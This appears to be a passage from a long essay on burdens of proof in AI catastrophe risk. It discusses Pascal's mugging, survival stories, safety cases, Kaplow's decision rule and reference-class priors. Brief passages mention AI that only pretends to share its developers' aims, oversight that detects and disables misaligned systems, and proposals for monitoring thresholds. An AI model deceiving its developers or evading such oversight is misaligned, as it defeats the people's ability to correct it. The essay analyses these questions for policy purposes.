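If worse predicted disasters require less evidence, anyone can block any technology by describing a bad enough one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim doubts it, but the stranger can always name a reward so large that even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

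Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising a concern, and that in the case of AI the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is open to the objection, because it suggests that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", would count against the sceptics. But there is also some tiny probability that AI will save humanity from another disaster, and multiplying that by infinity counts just as heavily in favour of building it, which leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described.

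Price's answer holds even if the experts are probably wrong. Suppose someone gives the experts who put the risk at 10% only a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and thinks there is no risk if they are wrong. The risk is then still 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Price's airline figure. But his answer makes probability matter again, so somebody has to support the figures. By Price's own account, the experts are mostly worried about AI that pursues its assigned goals in ways its makers did not intend. Their figures are much weaker evidence about intent-aligned AI, so anyone using his argument for the conditional claim needs a separate estimate.

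### Stories of how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of explaining how humanity will survive AI on anyone who is confident that it will. They see four main ways it could survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", extremely powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. In "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

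Each story has its own difficulty. The money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau less likely, for example, and a ban would have to hold all over the world for thousands of years. Humanity is lost only if all four stories fail, so

P(doom) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where each p is the chance that a story comes true if the ones before it have failed. If every p is 50%, the chance of doom is 6.25%. If every p is 90%, it is 1 in 10,000, and if every p is 10%, it is about 66%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the chance of doom down to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% for every story unreasonably confident, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

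The formula is a good way to make optimists state their assumptions, but the 6.25% depends as much on the number of stories as on any evidence. A fifth story, also at 50%, would halve it to about 3%, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. The lack of a convincing story also does not show that disaster is likely. Few people in 1950 could have explained how the world would avoid nuclear war for the next 75 years, but it did, perhaps partly by luck.

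The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a published reply, welcomed the shift in the burden of proof but argued that the model leaves out harm that builds up slowly. She compared it to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years with nothing visibly wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from the others. Eventually the system is so weak that one shock brings it down. Moderately capable AI, spread through governments, armies and markets, could weaken these institutions in a similar way, and a technical plateau would then not be enough to save humanity.

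Vredenburgh also found a gap in the precautionary principle. Suppose a regulator blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company releases 100 AI systems that each add 0.1%. Every release passes, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. The whole programme would fail if the regulator judged it at once. The principle gives no reason to judge the programme rather than each release, so a builder could meet the burden of proof every time and still cause a catastrophe. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would choose to judge the whole programme, given how they have handled climate change.

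The conditional claim needs different stories. If a terrorist group told an obedient AI to destroy humanity and it complied, the AI would be intent-aligned with the group but would lack the protective goals that the alignment story requires. Anyone confident that intent-aligned AI would be safe therefore still has to explain what will restrain the people giving the orders.

### Drug trials and safety cases

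Drug approval shows that an industry can bear the burden of proof and still thrive. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing it for safety, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress then required makers to submit safety data, but an application succeeded automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept sending the application back because the evidence of safety was too weak. She did not have to prove that the drug was harmful, and when she began, nobody had linked it to birth defects. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Since 1962 makers have needed the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug. Sachs points out that the US drug industry has stayed inventive and very profitable under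 this system, and that the FDA has faster procedures for drugs that seriously ill patients need.

A drug is easier to test safely than a superintelligence would be. The maker can try it on animals, then a few volunteers, and stop if something goes wrong. The maker also has to produce the drug before anyone can approve it, which is acceptable because a drug in a laboratory harms nobody outside. If people fear that an AI system will escape control as soon as it exists, or that its owner will misuse it in private, requiring a licence to sell it would come too late to prevent either.

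Nobody can test a nuclear power station by making it melt down repeatedly, so the nuclear industry relies more on argument. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the industry in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator identifies what could cause harm, removes those hazards where possible, reduces the rest and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

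Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted templates. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI omit much of the method the name implies. Most of these cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one step in showing that. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Their sample case covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and requires evidence on each from development, release and later monitoring. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can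 become "paper safety", a formality that approves what the company already planned to do.

A company that writes its safety case after training will probably find it hard to conclude that it should not have trained the model. But starting earlier does not settle how safe the model must be. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing extinction, a standard risk assessment would seem to treat the severity as infinite. To deal with this, they turn to the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the party responsible for the risk may decide that reducing it further is not worth the cost. Nuclear operators make that decision under established regulations and industry standards, which AI developers mostly lack.

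Builders can also meet a standard without making anything safer. Suppose a medical AI has to be right at least 60% of the time for men and for women separately. One model scores 90% for men and 50% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that assigns each patient to one of the two at random will score 70% for both groups and pass. A regulator who sees only the results cannot tell this company from one whose model scores 70% for everyone, and has to admit both or neither. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator who sees only results can keep out every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Requirements with several separate parts often break this condition, and safety standards tend to have many parts.

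### Who wants AI companies to bear the burden

Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that AI developers, like the makers of any other product, should have to show that their systems are safe. He admitted that this was a very high standard. He wrote that it is impractical to show that a pit bull is safe around everyone, and that it would be even harder to show this for a more capable agent. The best he hoped for was to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If he is right, his rule amounts to a ban, because no regulator would license a drug on those terms.

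In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

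Under this proposal, nobody has to prove that superintelligence is dangerous before the ban begins. Scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and from weaker systems, because the ban would stop anyone from building superintelligence to study it. Public support is a different kind of condition, since people could reasonably refuse a technology that every expert considered safe.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It wanted the test for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in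 September to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It said that without shared standards, the more careful companies would fall behind. It did not name anyone to judge whether safeguards were sufficient.

One of OpenAI's reasons is that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is close to the conditional claim, but OpenAI gave no argument for it. Better monitoring might help with that problem, but it would do little if the owners of an obedient system wanted to use it to harm others, because they would be the ones monitoring it.

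## The view that evidence and consequences decide

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that in most discussions it is a mistake, though a common one, to assume that one side must bear the burden of proof. They think an unequal burden makes sense only if it serves the purpose of the discussion. If the purpose is to find out what is true, an unequal burden usually gets in the way, and everyone who holds a view owes reasons for it. So Dai and Ngo must meet the same standard of support, Dai for his belief that AI is dangerous and Ngo for his belief that the danger deserves very little credence.

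### Trials, debates and ladders

Formal debates have a burden of proof because they are contests. One debating association in Auckland tells its adjudicators that an argument, however weak, stands until the other team rebuts it. If a team gets a fact wrong and its opponents miss the error, the adjudicator cannot penalise the team. These rules are a reasonable way to find out which team argues better, but nobody would use them to study the topic.

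Courts sometimes refuse to consider good evidence, even though trials look like a search for truth. New Zealand police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a group campaigning to reform marijuana laws. The judge ruled that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. The ruling discouraged illegal searches but did nothing to establish whether Fowlie had broken the law. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that the presumption of innocence is a rule about how courts should treat an accused person.

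Dare and Kingsbury find the same pattern in decisions about safety. A handyman comes to clean the gutters of a two-storey house and discovers that his ladder is too short. The owner offers his own, and the handyman asks for some assurance that it is safe. The owner has to provide it because the handyman could die if he wrongly trusts the ladder, whereas the gutters would just stay dirty if he wrongly distrusts it. The owner's burden doesn't come from having made a claim about the ladder. The handyman can refuse to climb even while thinking that the ladder is probably fine. Dare and Kingsbury regard the precautionary principle as a rule of this kind, which guides what a regulator should allow rather than what anyone should believe.

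### The cause of ulcers

In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983 two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. In one of Marshall's studies every participant with a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions for its meeting that year, including Marshall's. He later swallowed a mixture containing the bacterium to give himself gastritis. In 1988 he and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics that confirmed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

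Dare and Kingsbury think the doctors went wrong by treating the acid theory as the default until there was overwhelming evidence against it. They accept that people with a new theory often have more work to do, because supporters of the old one can point to existing evidence. But they think both theories should have to meet the same standard.

One way to test Ngo's demand that bold claims have thorough support is to ask why he gives Dai's claim low credence. If his reason is evidence, such as the record of earlier technologies, he can produce it and Dai can examine it. If he doubts the claim only because it is new and alarming, he is repeating the doctors' mistake.

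The doctors had a better excuse for being slow to prescribe antibiotics. By the 1980s, drugs that reduced stomach acid healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, whereas the first widely used antibiotic against the bacterium had unpleasant ones. A doctor could have believed Marshall and still waited for stronger evidence before changing a patient's treatment. Dare and Kingsbury accept that this may have justified a heavier burden of proof on the new treatment. With AI, by contrast, evidence can be too weak to make the danger likely but strong enough to justify precautions.

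People who hold this view also accept that an unequal burden sometimes helps people find the truth. The law often leaves the buyer of a used car to discover its faults, because the seller has a reason to hide them. Tax law makes taxpayers prove their income, because they have the records. An AI company has the records, like the taxpayer, and a reason to hide faults, like the car seller, so the tax example favors putting the burden on the company and the car example favors putting it on others. A rule that made the company prove its case would probably also need something like a tax audit.

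### Having evidence and presenting it

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, replied that a duty to have evidence differs from a duty to present it. They agreed with Dare and Kingsbury about the duty to have evidence, because anything that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. Someone who only wants the truth therefore has no reason to hold either to an easier standard.

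Even when people are only trying to find the truth, one side can have a greater duty to present evidence, because people have limited time. Someone who says the Crimean War was faked should argue first. So should someone who already has evidence that everyone else would have to hunt for. Aijaz and colleagues compare these expectations to the ordinary rules of conversation, which people can break for a good reason.

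On this view, Ngo could fairly ask Dai to write a better post, and Sachs could fairly ask chemical companies to hand over their data, but neither request changes how likely the danger is.

### When a threshold is needed

In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007) distinguish the goal of law from the goal of much ordinary argument. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People discussing a question often want only to become more or less confident of the answer, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes any particular point. Suppose an argument raises someone's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 8%. They still think disaster unlikely, and a judge would find the case unproven, even though the argument quadrupled their estimate.

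*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the legal model with an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A landowner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a second man advises against it. The investor will keep his money unless he becomes convinced that the property is profitable, so the second man can win without saying anything. The landowner therefore bears a burden of proof even outside court.

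But Wigmore's investor has to make a decision, and Hahn and Oaksford say a threshold is needed when there is a decision to make. Doubt favours the second man only because an unsure investor does nothing. With AI, who benefits from doubt depends on the law. It favours companies if they may build whatever they like, but favours their critics if companies need a licence.

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, call the burden "evidential" when mistakes in either direction are equally bad and "prudential" when they are not. The question of whether a food additive is harmful can involve either kind. A chemist who only wants the facts has no reason to prefer one error to the other, but a health official should worry more about approving a poison than about banning a harmless colouring. The official still needs to consider how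 plausible the harm was to begin with. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that precaution can otherwise paralyse policy, as when people fear that mobile phones cause cancer without considering how weak the radiation is.

### Kaplow's rule

Kaplow derived a rule that combines the prior, the evidence and the costs of error. It applies to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear power station or approve a drug. Suppose an activity is either harmful (H) or benign (B), and a regulator with evidence e must permit or prohibit it. Gain is the benefit of prohibiting it if it is harmful: the harm avoided, minus any good the activity would have done. Loss is the cost of prohibiting it if it is benign, usually the benefits that people would have had from it. The regulator should prohibit the activity if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

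P(H | e) × Gain > P(B | e) × Loss

Dividing both sides by P(B | e) × Gain puts the probabilities on one side and the consequences on the other:

P(H | e) / P(B | e) > Loss / Gain

By Bayes' rule, the updated odds on the left equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

[P(H) / P(B)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | B)] > Loss / Gain

Dividing by the prior odds gives the strength of evidence that the regulator needs:

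P(e | H) / P(e | B) > [P(B) / P(H)] × [Loss / Gain]

If Loss equals Gain, the last term is 1 and the regulator should prohibit whatever is more likely harmful than not. Kaplow (2012) argued in a longer article, *Burden of Proof*, that Loss and Gain would be equal only by coincidence. A driving examiner should demand more assurance from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary motorist. Doctors routinely reason this way. They may suggest vitamins to a patient who probably won't benefit, but reserve a dangerous cancer treatment for patients who almost certainly need it.

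In one of his numerical examples, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient does not have a certain disease, and the test for it is uninformative, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Treating a healthy patient does one hundredth as much harm as treating a sick patient does good. Treatment is therefore justified if the likelihood ratio is above 4 × 1/100, or 0.04, so the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient is probably well.

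### A technology with a 1% chance of catastrophe

Suppose people give a new technology a 1% prior probability of causing a catastrophe, or odds of 99 to 1 against. They would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99 to believe that the catastrophe is more likely than not, but they may need much weaker evidence to justify a restriction.

If restricting a benign technology would cost one tenth as much as restricting a dangerous one would save, the required ratio is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9. Evidence of that strength raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to only about 9%. If the cost is one thousandth of the saving, the required ratio is 0.099, and the restriction is justified whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose a test then gives a mildly reassuring result, one that is twice as probable if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous. The ratio is 0.5, and the probability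 of catastrophe falls to about 0.5%. This is still above 0.1%, so the restriction should stay. To remove it, the builder needs evidence about ten times as probable if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous.

| Prior probability of catastrophe | Loss / Gain | Likelihood ratio needed to restrict | Result if there is no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | go ahead |
| 1% | 1/10 | 9.9 | go ahead |
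| 1% | 1/1,000 | 0.099 | restrict |
| 0.01% | 1/1,000 | about 10 | go ahead |

Someone in the third row can be 99.5% sure that a technology is safe and still vote to restrict it. They would contradict themselves only if they also said the technology was probably dangerous.

The last column shows who bears the burden of proof. Having no evidence corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. If restriction requires a ratio above 1, the builders may proceed until somebody produces evidence of danger. If it requires a ratio below 1, they have to wait until somebody produces evidence of safety. With a 1% prior, the burden shifts when Loss/Gain is 1/99.

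Ngo's view and Price's view follow from the same rule with different inputs. Ngo was writing about belief, where errors in either direction count equally, so Loss/Gain is 1 and only the low prior raises the evidence required. At a prior of 0.1%, he would need a likelihood ratio above 999 before thinking the danger more likely than not. Price was writing about action, and he took the possible harm to be so large that even a small probability would matter. The two could agree on every fact about AI and still reach these different views. Cowen disagreed with people like Price mostly about Loss, because he expected great benefits from AI.

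The rule leaves out parts of the earlier arguments. Sachs wanted chemical companies to bear the burden partly because they could pay for tests and because the people at risk had not consented. Kaplow's formula takes the evidence as given and has no term for consent. But a company that loses its case when evidence is missing has a reason to look for it, and Kaplow notes that a rule's strictness affects how much evidence people produce. Sachs's argument is about this effect, and it can justify making the builder do the tests even where the formula would let the technology go ahead without them.

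Loss and Gain also depend on the particular restriction. Suppose the evidence has raised the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, so that a measure is worthwhile if its Loss is less than about one fiftieth of its Gain. A law that makes companies report dangerous test results might waste $1 billion if the technology is benign and save $200 billion if it is not, by catching some disasters in time. Its ratio of Loss to Gain is 1/200, so it is worthwhile. A ban might cost $500 billion in the first case and save $10 trillion in the second. It would prevent far more harm, but its ratio is 1/20, so it is not worthwhile. People who debate whether AI is dangerous enough "to regulate" without specifying the regulation overlook this difference.

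The rule includes no comparison with other technologies. A regulator who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons may still have good reason to restrict it. If the only available measures would not work, even a regulator who thinks AI is uniquely dangerous may have good reason not to restrict it. The conditional claim affects which measures are worth taking, because measures against misaligned AI have little Gain if the danger comes from obedient AI.

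### Choosing the numbers

The formula gives a clear answer only to people who agree on the numbers. Suppose one person gives a technology a 10% chance of catastrophe and sets Loss/Gain at 1/1,000. The required likelihood ratio is 0.009, so they will support a restriction unless the evidence is at least 111 times as probable if the technology is safe. Another person, who gives it a 0.1% chance and sets Loss/Gain at 1/10, needs a ratio of about 100 to support the same restriction. Ordinary evidence will not make these two agree, but they can at least use the formula to see whether they disagree about the prior, the loss from a restriction or the harm it would prevent.

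Kaplow acknowledges that lawyers dispute the use of priors in court, but replies that nobody would interpret a medical test without considering how common the disease is. That is a good answer for diseases, because doctors can count patients. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest relying on expert agreement where there is nothing to count, so that a believer in flying saucers cannot simply declare a high prior for alien visits. Astronomers largely agree about alien visitors, but experts on AI disagree about catastrophe, which leaves open what prior an unprecedented technology should have.

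The consequences of being wrong can be just as hard to settle. Pigliucci and Boudry illustrate this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks eternal punishment. They point out that a god might instead forgive unbelievers or reward them for thinking critically, so the supposed harm of disbelief assumes a particular theology. They expect less trouble in disputes about precaution, where people tend to agree that the harm would be terrible and argue about its probability. That is only partly true of AI, because most people agree that human extinction would be terrible but disagree about what humanity would lose by slowing AI down.

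Very large stakes make the evidence irrelevant. If the Gain is a billion times the Loss and the prior probability of danger is 1%, the builder needs evidence about ten million times as probable if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous, and no realistic test is that good. This is Pascal's mugging again. Kaplow's point about criminal trials helps a little. High stakes alone don't justify a high standard of proof, because they make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the right standard unchanged. If AI could also prevent catastrophes, as Cowen expected, the ratio of Gain to Loss might fall enough for evidence to affect the decision.

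Kaplow also assumes that everyone obeys a prohibition and that enforcing it costs nothing. These assumptions are nearly true of a nuclear power station, which a utility could hardly run in secret. But if a country bans a dangerous technology and foreign companies would build it anyway in four cases out of five, the Gain falls to a fifth of its original value. If the Loss stays the same, the required ratio in the earlier example rises from 9.9 to 49.5.

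### Waiting for more evidence

A choice between permitting and banning a technology leaves out the option of gathering more evidence first. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of net harm, and banning it if it is benign would cost $10 billion. Permitting it has an expected cost of $10 billion and banning it $9.9 billion, so a ban is only slightly better. Now suppose a year of testing would cost $500 million and reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Testing first would then cost only $500 million in total. Even if the test missed one real danger in five, the expected cost would be $2.5 billion, about a quarter of the expected cost of deciding now.

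Kaplow analyses a similar choice in court cases, where a judge or an agency can drop a case early or investigate further. The strength of evidence needed to continue depends on how much work the investigation would take, which can range from asking one witness to searching a huge organisation's documents. It can be right to drop a case with fairly strong evidence and pursue one with weaker evidence, if the second is easy to resolve. By the same reasoning, a test of an AI system that takes little effort may be worth running even if few people find the worry behind it convincing.

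Staged release applies this idea to a product, much as drug trials do. A company can give a new system to a thousand people before giving it to a million. This works badly if the system is harmless until it controls something important. If building the system is already dangerous, the test carries part of the risk and would cost far more than $500 million in the example above.

### Projects that nobody starts

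Strict approval rules also affect what people attempt in the first place. A drug company may abandon promising research if it doubts that regulators will approve the result, and a property developer may not draw up plans that a zoning board could reject. Kaplow calls the loss of useful activity "chilling" and the prevention of harmful activity "deterrence". For penalties imposed after the event, where the only aim is to influence behaviour beforehand, he derives a different rule:

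P(e | H) / P(e | B) > [Chilled × Loss] / [Deterred × Gain]

Chilled and Deterred reflect how many useful and harmful acts people give up when penalties become slightly more likely. The prior probabilities have disappeared, so the result depends on how people respond to the rule rather than on how common harmful acts were to begin with.

Approval of a new technology has both kinds of effect, so Kaplow would add them together. A licensing law for AI might stop a large company from training a dangerous model, but it might also stop a small company that could not afford the application from building a tool to read X-rays. The 1% example counts only a technology that has already reached the regulator, so it understates the harm of a strict rule that mainly discourages projects like the X-ray tool, and the benefit of one that mainly discourages dangerous projects.

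## What starting probability an unprecedented technology deserves

Insurers set a driver's premium from the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. The choice of class matters little for car insurance. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice matters more for political events. In 2015, when Greece looked likely to give up the euro, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. These events happen at different rates, and there is no rule for choosing which class to use.

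AI is an invention, a source of power, a potential weapon and a commercial product, and the starting probability depends on which of these categories we use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and much of the disagreement between Ngo and Dai stems from it. The claim that AI is uniquely dangerous will seem bold to someone who starts from the record of inventions, but may not to someone who starts from the record of weapons.

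### One chance in n + 2

Laplace worked out what to expect after a long run of identical results. If none of n cases has ended in disaster, his rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at

1 / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of disaster, p, and that before the first case every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A run of n harmless cases has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run makes high values of p unlikely. Averaging p over the values that remain plausible gives

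∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary harmless case to the record.

Calling a technology uniquely dangerous ranks it against others rather than predicting a disaster, so the calculation is slightly different. If n old technologies and one new one arrived in random order of danger, the new one would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the most dangerous. The table gives both figures for three reference classes, assuming that no technology has yet caused a global catastrophe.

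| Earlier technologies counted as similar | Chance that the next one causes a global catastrophe | Chance that the next one is the most dangerous so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 assorted inventions | 1% | 1% |
| 10 that greatly raised human power | 8% | 9% |
| 2 that could destroy a civilisation (nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens) | 25% | 33% |

So "incredibly bold" describes the unique-danger claim well in the first row but poorly in the last, even though all three rows use the same formula and history.

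Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows nothing except the record. He calculated that 5,000 years of sunrises gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood why it rises would give far higher odds. People know a lot about technologies too. If bicycles and hydrogen bombs are both in the class, the rule gives them the same chance of ending civilisation, which nobody believes. The record is also unfinished. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a global nuclear war, but counting them as harmless assumes that there will never be one.

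The rule also has an odd starting point, because it gives 50% when there is no record. By that rule, the first people to make fire should have expected a 50% chance of global catastrophe. Statisticians sometimes use a different assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1 and leads to 0.5/(n + 1). The three figures for catastrophe then become 0.5%, 4.5% and 17%, so the choice of class still affects the result much more than the choice of formula.

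### Mammoths and recalled cars

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff gathered dozens of possible benchmarks for superhuman AGI and used them to estimate a starting probability that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He called the exercise rough and recommended adjusting the figures in light of other arguments.

Over fifty years, known threats to human survival such as asteroids and supernovae gave an average probability of about 0.005%. Serious product defects, such as those that led to car recalls or drug withdrawals, gave 2.3%. Threatening inventions gave 3.9%, and the arrival of a newly intelligent or invasive species gave 6.7%.

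The species figure depends heavily on which species belong in the class. About half of all very large animal species, such as mammoths, died out after humans spread across the world. If humans are the only precedent, the prior is therefore about 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions they had caused. Counting all eight great ape species lowers the figure to about 6%, and counting some 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

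The method of averaging makes a difference of similar size. The ordinary weighted mean of his fifty-year figures was 3.75%, but the geometric mean, which very small figures pull down much further, was 0.03%. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with a different one. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. In his example, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

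That comparison has little bearing on the conditional claim, because humans were never trying to do what mammoths wanted. Earlier inventions are a better class for intent-aligned AI, since they mostly did what their users wanted and caused harm through accidents or through the users' own aims. For this class, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.6% when he counted inventions one by one to 6.3% when he grouped them into broad categories. The second formula gives these figures for about 80 and about seven cases without extinction, respectively. Seven such cases are weak evidence of safety, because even if each had carried a 48% chance of extinction, all seven would have passed without it about one time in a hundred.

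### Electricity as the model

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for an ordinary starting point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to change how they work, and regulators limit its use where mistakes are dangerous. A system also has to work reliably on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it control of anything important. They expected AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality and the bad working conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

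"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years. The chance of resolving the uncertainty is a good reason to do research but, as with Garfinkel's 10%, it doesn't justify lowering the estimate in advance.

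The argument from slow adoption also covers only part of the danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. For misuse they relied on a separate argument, that society can strengthen its defences. Electricity's slow spread through factories is therefore a reason to expect employment to change gradually, but a much weaker reason to give the conditional claim a low prior.

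Narayanan set another limit on the framework in a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said it was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) had already rejected the framework, mainly on the expectation that such a loop would begin within two to ten years. People who share that expectation will find the history of electricity a poor guide, and that history cannot show whether they are right.

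Others dispute the comparison. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed Narayanan for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), remarked that anything on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) went further, objecting that arguing from continuity, if taken to its limit, would rule out any change greater than all earlier ones. It quoted the Roman poet Lucretius on the man who thinks a small river mighty because he has never seen a larger one. That is a fair criticism of anyone who gives such a change no chance, but not of someone who gives it 1% or 9%, as in the table, because they already expect an occasional change greater than any before it.

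Two writers who claimed no expertise in AI published an essay about it in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They had spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change, nuclear power and similar issues from what they saw as environmentalists' predictions of apocalypse. They had learned that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people admit. They thought people debating AI focused far too much on human extinction and too little on governments, criminals and others using AI to do terrible damage.

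This view is compatible with a high starting probability of disaster. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. If the old risks include nuclear war, a new risk that resembles them could be very large. The resemblance is more a reason to doubt that a technology is uniquely dangerous than to doubt that it is dangerous.

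### Dai's trend

Dai reasoned from a historical trend rather than from a count of inventions or alarms. He thought that as civilisation had grown more powerful, the harm it risked doing to itself had grown too. His evidence was the two world wars, climate change, and the risks of nuclear war and man-made pandemics, which accumulate every year. Superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything before it, so he was only extending the trend in expecting it to be dangerous. He added that nobody could have removed the earlier dangers by solving one self-contained technical problem, so he saw no reason to expect that solving intent alignment would remove this one.

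If he is right about the trend, the table's assumption of random ordering is wrong. When dangers rise steadily, each new one sets a record, so predicting another record is no bolder than predicting that a growing child will be taller next year.

But the trend is clearer for possible harm than for actual harm. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and no war since has come close, although weapons have become far more destructive. Greater power also helps people protect themselves, for example with vaccines and storm warnings. And the trend describes civilisation as a whole, whereas the unique-danger claim is about one technology. Printing and electricity both raised human power enormously, and neither was the most dangerous technology of its time. Dai's evidence gives good support to the claim that a world with superhuman AI would be more dangerous than today's, but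 less to the claim that AI itself would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

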